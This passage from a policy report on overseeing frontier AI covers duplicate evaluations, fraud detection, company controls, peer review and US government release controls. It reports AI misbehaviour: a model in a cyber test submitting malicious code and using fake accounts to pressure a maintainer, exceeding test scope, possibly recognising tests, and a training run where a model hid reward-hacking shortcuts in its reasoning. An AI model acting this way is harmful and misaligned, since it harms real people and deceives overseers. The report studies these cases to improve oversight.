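A check can also do harm directly. In July 2026, AISI (2026) discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity evaluations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm, but it had deliberately given the model internet access and run the test without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's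 intended scope and affected real people or organisations. If five more bodies had run similar tests with the same precautions, they would have exposed more people to the same risk. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

A second investigation proved useful afterwards, when AISI and Anthropic each studied why the model had behaved this way. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved or because they had recognised the test. The two investigations couldn't settle this, but someone who had read only one might have thought it was settled. Landau said an organisation without duplication would never discover this kind of doubt.

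### Who discovers corporate fraud

Corporate fraud offers some evidence on what many different checkers achieve. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They removed weak cases and kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first brought it to light. In 64 cases, it was the company's own management or board. The table covers the other 152, and its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

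| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator | 6.6% | 5.7% |
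| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, the two groups with an official duty to look for fraud, together revealed only 17% of these cases. Employees and industry regulators often came across fraud while doing other work. At Northeast Utilities, for example, an employee discovered management's misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. A country that had copied only the SEC and the audit from the American system would have left out most of the people who revealed these frauds.

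Incentives mattered as well as knowledge. In healthcare, where an employee who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds. In other industries they revealed 14%. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees who gave their names said that, as a result, they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where somebody else revealed it.

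Existing checkers can also improve. After a new auditing standard in 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, their share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24%. Other reforms came at around the same time, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. Still, a government considering a new overseer should first ask whether it could get more from the ones it has.

The figures show who exposed each fraud first, but not whether it would have come to light without them. An auditor might have found a fraud a month after a journalist did, and a good board may prevent frauds that never appear in the data. The sample also leaves out every fraud that nobody discovered. In a later paper, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after Enron, because those companies came under unusually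 close scrutiny. They estimated that in normal times only a third of corporate frauds come to light.

That is a poor result for so many groups. If the ten in the table had worked independently and equally well, each would have had to miss about 96% of frauds for two-thirds to escape them all. Either most of the groups almost never find a fraud or they tend to miss the same ones, and probably both are true.

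Outside checks may work less well for AI than for company fraud. Short sellers can only bet against publicly traded companies, and a dangerous model doesn't necessarily lower the share price. Investigators can study false accounts years after a fraud, and exposing it late still helps, but an AI agent that breaks out of a test may do its damage within days. The strongest lesson for AI is that people who learn about a company through their ordinary work can find and report what official checkers miss, provided that speaking up doesn't ruin them.

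### Choosing the next checker

Suppose a government already has the three checkers from the beta-factor example, who jointly miss 7.4% of faults, and can afford one more. A fourth laboratory of the same quality, with the same information and the same kinds of test, would lower that to 6.3%. The government could instead set up a reporting line for hospital staff who notice an AI system making odd mistakes. If the line missed 60% of faults, twice as many as a single laboratory, but for unrelated reasons, the joint miss rate would fall to 4.4%, which is lower than any number of extra laboratories could achieve.

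No checker is fully independent of the others, and hospital staff using a model won't notice that it can help design a weapon. The best addition therefore depends on which faults the existing checkers are all likely to miss. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. If the existing checkers all test models before release, a team that investigates incidents will probably add more than another testing laboratory. If they all rely on the developer's summaries, the next one should see the original records. Governments should care more about these differences than about the number of checkers.

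## What companies can check themselves, and where that fails

A developer can test its models before anyone else can, and outside overseers build on much of what it finds. But its testers work for the same company as the people who want to launch, so how well the checks work depends a lot on how the company arranges the testers' jobs.

### The controls inside a developer

The safety framework comes first, because the other controls need a standard to check against. Most frameworks consist largely of promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) describes its own first framework, from 2023, this way. For example, a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would need stricter protection against misuse and theft.

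The teams that build the models apply the framework day to day. A bad result delays their work, so a company needs other people to challenge them. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do next. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and release and oversees how the company carries out its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in each arrangement. OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the advisory group. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them, and an officer who does both is partly checking their own work.

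Internal audit is a permanent function that examines whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Internal auditors check whether the company has a dependable way of deciding if a model is safe enough to release, whereas a safety advisory group assesses the particular model.

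Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels that the auditors can check. The first is the model itself, including whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it behaves. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls, logs and incident response. The third is governance, which includes who can block a release and who can override the block. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about governance last longest and cost least, but an auditor who looked only at governance could approve a well-designed committee even if the test results it received were useless.

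Auditors who see more technical detail can give better assurance, but they also create another way for secrets to leak. An in-house team is easier to trust with secrets, but its criticism is harder to trust. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company audited once a year could release three between audits.

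The board or one of its committees should receive the auditors' findings and be able to act on them. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand reports from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse their decisions. But directors who hear only from those leaders will have trouble knowing when to use that power. Anthropic also briefs a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

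Staff need a way to report problems that doesn't run through the managers who caused them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, it also goes to a board member. The company promises to protect people who report and to tell the board every quarter about the reports it received, including those it couldn't substantiate.

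Such a channel works only if enough people know what is going on. Anthropic used to promise to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff with regular clearance. In July 2026 it narrowed the promise to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, because some of the material was too sensitive to share more widely. That is a reasonable security measure, but it reduces the number of people who could notice if the public version were misleading.

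### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, working for the organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. They scored each criterion from 0%, when the framework doesn't mention it, to 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed it.

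The overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The table shows the results for the controls described above.

| Control | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| An executive in charge of risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies scored 0% |
| People who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia, 50% | Seven scored 10% or less |
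| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0% |
| External audit and review | G42, 90% | Anthropic scored 75%, OpenAI 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% |
| A board committee for risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine scored 10% or less |
| Protected channels for staff | Anthropic and G42, 90% | OpenAI scored 25%, with a whistleblower policy but no promise against retaliation |

G42, an Emirati company, does well here, but SaferAI helped write its framework. Anthropic's 75% for external review is also less impressive than it looks, because the reviewer it commissions about once a year checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures keep anyone safe.

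These scores rate only what companies have written, so a company that ignores a good framework will outscore one with good habits and a short framework. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. They say that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which companies follow their frameworks.

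A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% for governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% for risk analysis. Nobody yet seems to know how to do some of that analysis well. Banks, however, have long had governance structures such as risk officers, internal auditors and board committees, so an AI company that lacks them could adopt them without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

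All 12 companies in the study scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The study scored Anthropic on its May 2025 framework. Anthropic's current framework lets outside reviewers of its risk reports publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company, but it requires these reviews only in narrow circumstances.

### What only the company can know

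Some problems are visible only to somebody who has watched the training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes one involving reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. For instance, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

Developers can often catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because the model may mention the shortcut there. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's actual solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

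Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them without mentioning it. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, it took about 126 by the end, about 46 of them without mentioning it. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have seen a fall from 89 to 80 and might have concluded that the training was working.

Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that penalising the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

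An outside tester with only the finished model would have seen cleaner reasoning but couldn't have known why it was cleaner. Google knew because it had the solutions, the reasoning from every stage and a record of what the penalty applied to. The run was not part of any production model, so it isn't evidence that a released Gemini hides its shortcuts. It does give outside overseers a good reason to ask every developer whether any penalty in training affected the model's reasoning.

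Records don't help if nobody knows what to look for. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less reliable as evidence. People didn't realise this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### Why self-restraint weakens under competition

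Companies have often given up safety promises when keeping them became inconvenient. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card. Google said it had tested the model before release. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre. Also in April, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", although Fortune reported that the company was advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o.

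The frameworks have also loosened. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards in the February 2025 version of its framework, but dropped that commitment in the August version. Google DeepMind's newer version lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. If every company did this, each could justify its own releases by pointing to the others' while the total risk rose. Neither company gave a clear reason for the changes.

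Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. This is the most important retreat by a developer, partly because others had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its test results were often too ambiguous to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that a more capable model would need. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably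 need government help.

These reasons stem from a collective action problem. Suppose two rival developers must each decide whether to pause for safety work. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 8, and if both carry on, each gets 3. If only one pauses, it gets 1 and its rival gets 10. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get 3 instead of 8.

They could escape by agreeing to pause together. If p is the chance that the rival keeps its word, a company does better by joining than by carrying on in a race when:

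8p + 1 × (1 − p) > 3

This is true once p is above about 29%. But if a company thinks falling behind would be a disaster, worth −20 instead of 1, it needs to be 82% sure of its rival. The more a company fears falling behind, the better the evidence it needs about what its rival is doing.

Anthropic's current policy contains conditional promises. If it has strong evidence that every competitor close to building a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay its own models until it can match them. It will also delay if it has a clear lead. But it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether these conditions apply. Such promises aren't worth much until somebody can inspect all the companies they depend on.

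Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but partly changed their minds. The old promise was weaker than many people thought, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. It also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a very expensive pause. They think being honest about this is better than retaining a promise the company won't follow. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company decided to proceed.

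They still worry that a report describing high risk while justifying a release won't show the world that the danger is serious, as a pause would have. Other companies may also copy the retreat without copying the reports. Another worry is that Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress towards them. It said its public roadmap of these goals would cover four areas, including alignment, or making models behave as their developers intend. In November 2026 Cheng pointed out that the roadmap had no goal for alignment.

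That same month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories, who include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause.

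This criticism exposes a weakness in Anthropic's argument that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can say the same, and most probably do. The argument may be correct for one of them, but outsiders can't tell which one from what the companies say about themselves. However, the critics need an answer to the collective action problem, which would remain even if Anthropic had kept its promise and stopped.

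California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The fine gives companies a stronger reason to keep the promises they have made, but it could also encourage them to write vague promises, which are safer than precise ones. A law that relies on companies' own promises therefore needs to set a minimum for what they must promise.

### Checks by competitors

Other developers have the expertise that most outside overseers lack. They cooperate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon commits in its framework to exchanging information there about attack patterns and countermeasures, and Anthropic promised in its May 2025 framework to share evidence of certain dangerous capabilities there. This sharing helps members protect their own models but doesn't give any of them the job of inspecting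 another member.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. They relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards to make the tests more revealing. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help a simulated user with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models made fewer false statements on its factual tests, but mainly because they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests.

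Through the exchange, a competitor published tests of GPT-4.1, the model for which OpenAI had published no safety report. The two companies also used different tests, so they were less likely to miss the same faults. But neither saw the other's training records, so neither could have found a problem like the one in Google's training run. Either could refuse to take part next time, and a company that found something alarming in a competitor's models would have to decide whether to publish it when that competitor was about to publish findings about the company's own models.

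### Nuclear operators and Boeing

The American nuclear industry has a more developed form of peer review. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies running the country's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people work for a couple of weeks, and INPO then rates the plant. The industry's chief executives see the ratings at a joint meeting, but the public doesn't. A poor rating can also raise the plant's insurance premium.

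The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. Federal law also gave them a financial stake in each other's safety, since every reactor owner may have to contribute to compensation after a major accident. They could share what they knew with little risk of losing business to each other, because most sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices.

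Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on having the regulator behind it. But even together, INPO and the commission failed to notice that acid was eating through the thick steel of the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, only a thin inner lining was left there.

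Boeing's 737 MAX is the opposite case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work, because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all. Selected Boeing employees checked the company's designs on the agency's behalf while Boeing still paid them. The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

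Boeing had known of the danger. According to the House transportation committee's final report (2020), one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA knew about this, but the agency didn't. Boeing later made the software considerably more powerful, and important FAA officials didn't learn of that either. The company had strong commercial reasons to play the software down. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the new plane without simulator training, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if such training proved necessary. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employees who did certification work for the FAA said they perceived possible undue pressure.

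Four conditions separate the two cases:

1. At INPO the reviewers include people from other companies, who go home afterwards to a different employer. Boeing's checkers had Boeing managers.
2. A nuclear operator suffers if its neighbour has an accident, so it wants the neighbour's faults found. Nobody at Boeing with an interest in a rival's safety, or a rival with an interest in Boeing's, took part in the checks.
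3. Nuclear operators lose little by sharing what they know. Boeing was in a race with Airbus and had a reason to keep problems away from the FAA.
4. The nuclear regulator has its own inspectors stationed at every plant, and it can learn of a problem without INPO. The FAA had the legal power to refuse the 737 MAX, but for some of the most important facts it relied on Boeing.

Two cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, and nuclear plants also became safer for other reasons, including stricter rules after Three Mile Island. But on most of the conditions, frontier AI currently looks more like Boeing. Developers employ the safety teams that check them, and they are racing each other. A catastrophe at one company could bring harsh laws for all of them, which gives each some stake in the others' safety, but a smaller failure at one sends customers to its rivals.

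Governments could require each developer to admit reviewers from its competitors under strict secrecy rules, or make all developers help pay compensation when one of them causes a disaster. Each developer would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety while still competing with them. Governments would still need a regulator with its own technical staff, who can notice when a company's description of its system is no longer accurate.

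## What governments can do that no one else can

A regulator that notices a company's mistake still needs a way to make the company correct it. Governments have five main powers over a company that doesn't want to cooperate: they can demand information, test models, delay or block a release, punish misconduct, and decide which private checkers to recognise.

### Five public powers

A government needs a law that compels companies to answer its questions and staff who can understand the answers. Stein and colleagues found that American regulators can ask for information at any time in aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity, but only on suspicion in company accounting. A power that depends on suspicion would not have helped before the OpenAI incident, because the early signs were all inside the company. Even a strong legal power fails if the company answers only the exact question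 asked, or if nobody at the agency has time to read the reports it collects.

Anyone with access can test a model, but a government can make testing compulsory and use classified knowledge about weapons and attackers. The government needs the right kind of access to the model. A black-box test covers only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test also examines its internal workings. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing a single threat properly may take up to a dozen people. A government that tests badly may do more harm than one that doesn't test at all, because the public will take a clean result as official approval.

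Delaying or blocking a release calls for more legal care than the other powers. The government needs a law that permits it, a standard published beforehand so that companies know how to comply, and a court or other body that can overturn the decision. It also needs a deadline for deciding, because without one a short delay can turn into a ban that nobody has to justify.

This power also has a technical limit. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run the models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers then lose control of them, although export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

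Punishment works mainly by changing what a company expects to gain. If G is again what a company gains by hiding a problem, F is the fine and p is the chance of having to pay it, hiding doesn't pay when:

p × F > G

If a company would gain $50 million by hiding a problem and has a one in four chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter it. At the same odds, California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter only a company that stood to gain less than $250,000. But very large fines also discourage honesty. A company that expects to be ruined if it reports an accident may stop writing things down. Governments can reduce this problem by fining companies much less if they report themselves promptly.

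A government can decide whose audits count. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments accredit private auditors, set quality standards for them and impose consequences when they fail. To do this well, a government needs access to the auditors' files and enough expertise of its own to repeat some of their work. It also needs enough auditors to be able to lose one. When Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron, large companies had four big audit firms to choose from instead of five. A government with only three AI auditors might keep a bad one because the other two couldn't take on its clients.

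### How the British and American institutes test

Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as a government research organisation. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI isn't a regulator, and developers give it access by agreement. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and also tests models that developers volunteer. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered CAISI models before release since 2024, and many of the other leading developers joined them in May 2026.

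One advantage of voluntary access is that a company may show a friendly research institute things that it would make a regulator fight for in court. But the company can also refuse, or hand over the model too late for the results to affect the launch. Publishing the results often depends on the company's cooperation too. CAISI was freer to publish its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek because anyone could download them.

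AISI's latest cybersecurity test shows how much a government institute can find out when a developer does cooperate. In the test, a model tries to break into Zero Energy, a simulated computer network (or "cyber range") belonging to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted by AISI for models to find.

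OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in and completed the attack in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier AISI range, which had a planted route. It succeeded in only three of ten attempts. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before.

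However, AISI had misconfigured the test, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login credentials, but they effectively started as an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about their ability to move through a network than about their ability to get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two skills separately in the next version.

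If Sol had the same head start, the error probably doesn't explain why the Astra models did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times.

The other test conditions matter more. No security team was watching the network or fighting back, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. They come closer to showing what someone could do after stealing a model or getting around its safeguards. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than this test demanded.

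According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. On 17 November, OpenAI published its own report, which rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. AISI published its results on 1 December and said they supported that rating. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who want broader access. This is roughly how voluntary testing should work, but it isn't clear how much AISI's test contributed, since OpenAI had reached the same rating itself. The public also had to wait two weeks after the launch for an independent result.

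AISI can't block a release, which may have made it easier to report its setup error openly. If a failed test had automatically stopped the launch, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a good reason to attack the error, and AISI would have had a reason to play it down. A government that wants to block models based on test results should have someone other than the testers make that decision, and should give the testers time to repeat a flawed test first.

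### The American release controls of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The Trump administration had promised not to regulate AI heavily, but it now wanted to see such models before their public release. An early draft of an executive order would have given the government 90 days with each model. On 2 June, President Trump signed a version that cut that to 30 days.

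Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework for early access to AI models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Developers could voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system anyway without authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

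Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, and the action as a ban on foreigners using it. Anthropic withdrew both models, which were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

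The immediate cause seems to have been a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government had done no formal testing and had no agreed threshold for calling a model too dangerous. A senior official gave a different account in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the government no longer trusted Anthropic because the company had responded so badly to concerns about Fable 5's vulnerabilities.

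On 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

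By the next day, the government had partly lifted the ban on Anthropic's most advanced model but still controlled which companies could use it, according to Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. Both Anthropic models returned on 1 July. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

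The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. But Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House didn't release the document or disclose how it would measure models or when companies would start using the framework.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner argues this at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On Conner's account, the administration now acts as a licensing authority for frontier models, deciding what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when everyone else may have it. Companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

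The government can cite the order's wording and OpenAI's agreement to its request. Its power to impose export controls also long predates this framework. If the official's account is right, Anthropic's handling of a specific security problem caused the June action, and a more careful company would not have faced it.

Conner is more convincing about how the system works in practice. OpenAI's leaders knew that refusing could keep them out of the market for weeks, and Altman's announcement doesn't read like that of a company with a free choice. The president's opponents aren't alone in this view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the political right, described the programme as involuntary preapproval on the day GPT-5.6 appeared. But two cases within a month are weak evidence of a permanent system. Stronger evidence would come from seeing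 what happened to a developer that refused a request and released its model anyway.

In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

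Formal licensing of this kind would protect companies better than the current arrangement, because a company denied a license would at least know why and could appeal. The James Madison Institute would object that any such choke point will become a political tool for whoever controls it next. That worry is serious, but the events of June show that a government can find a choke point without a licensing law. A law that limits how the government uses this power is therefore probably safer than no law.

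Rasser wants options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 was one, because it let selected companies use the model while the government was deciding. Others could include switching off one dangerous ability or suspending one group of users.

The framework also leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models that anyone can download. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating American open models.

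### Staff, secrecy and self-interest

A government can't use any of these powers well without people who understand the models. Stein and colleagues based their estimate of hundreds of staff on other industries. American public bodies have about 1,800 people working on aviation audits, of whom 70% to 90% are technical specialists. Scaling that number down to the AI industry's 2024 American revenue, which they put at $25 billion, gives 600 to 900 people.

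Revenue is a poor guide to how many people are needed, however, because that depends more on the number of developers, new models and threats to test for. If revenue tripled, the same method would call for at least 1,800 people, even though a model with a billion users doesn't take many more people to test than one with a million.

Governments struggle to hire AI researchers because companies pay much more. AISI has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the British civil service, and the ordinary American federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. Leading AI companies advertise similar jobs at several hundred thousand dollars, not counting shares. Some people will accept less money for public work, especially if they get to see unreleased models from every company. But an institute that relies on their willingness to earn less will lose many of them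 after a few years, often to the companies they have been testing.

Stein and colleagues suggest requiring security clearances for some of the deeper tests of highly capable models, to protect dangerous test results. Keeping the rules themselves secret is much harder to justify. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* calls it "egregious" to classify the details of the voluntary system, because most staff at AI companies have no clearance and can't read the rules that apply to their work. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the finished framework still wasn't public.

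Secret rules also make political interference harder to detect. Since February, the Defense Department has been fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Transformer wrote that this history made it hard to tell whether the June action was about safety or about hurting a company the government disliked. The officials may have had good safety reasons, but they gave outsiders no way to check. Conner gives the hypothetical example of a government that secretly lets only one political party use a new model before an election.

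Governments also want to use these models themselves. The day after Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms on which the Defense Department could use its AI on classified systems, OpenAI signed a contract for that work. The NSA, which led the design of the early-access framework, both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it may see a model's hacking ability as both a danger and a useful tool. Early access could help it patch American systems before criminals get the model, but could also tempt it to keep quiet about a weakness it wants to exploit.

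Britain has a milder form of the same conflict. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a government cyber centre that is exploring how to use frontier models to defend public services. One of the centre's two partners is the department that AISI belongs to. This arrangement can help oversight, because officials who use a model every day may notice faults that testers miss. But a department that depends on a model will be reluctant to accept that it should be withdrawn. At a minimum, the people who test a model shouldn't report to the people who want to buy it.

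### China's filing system

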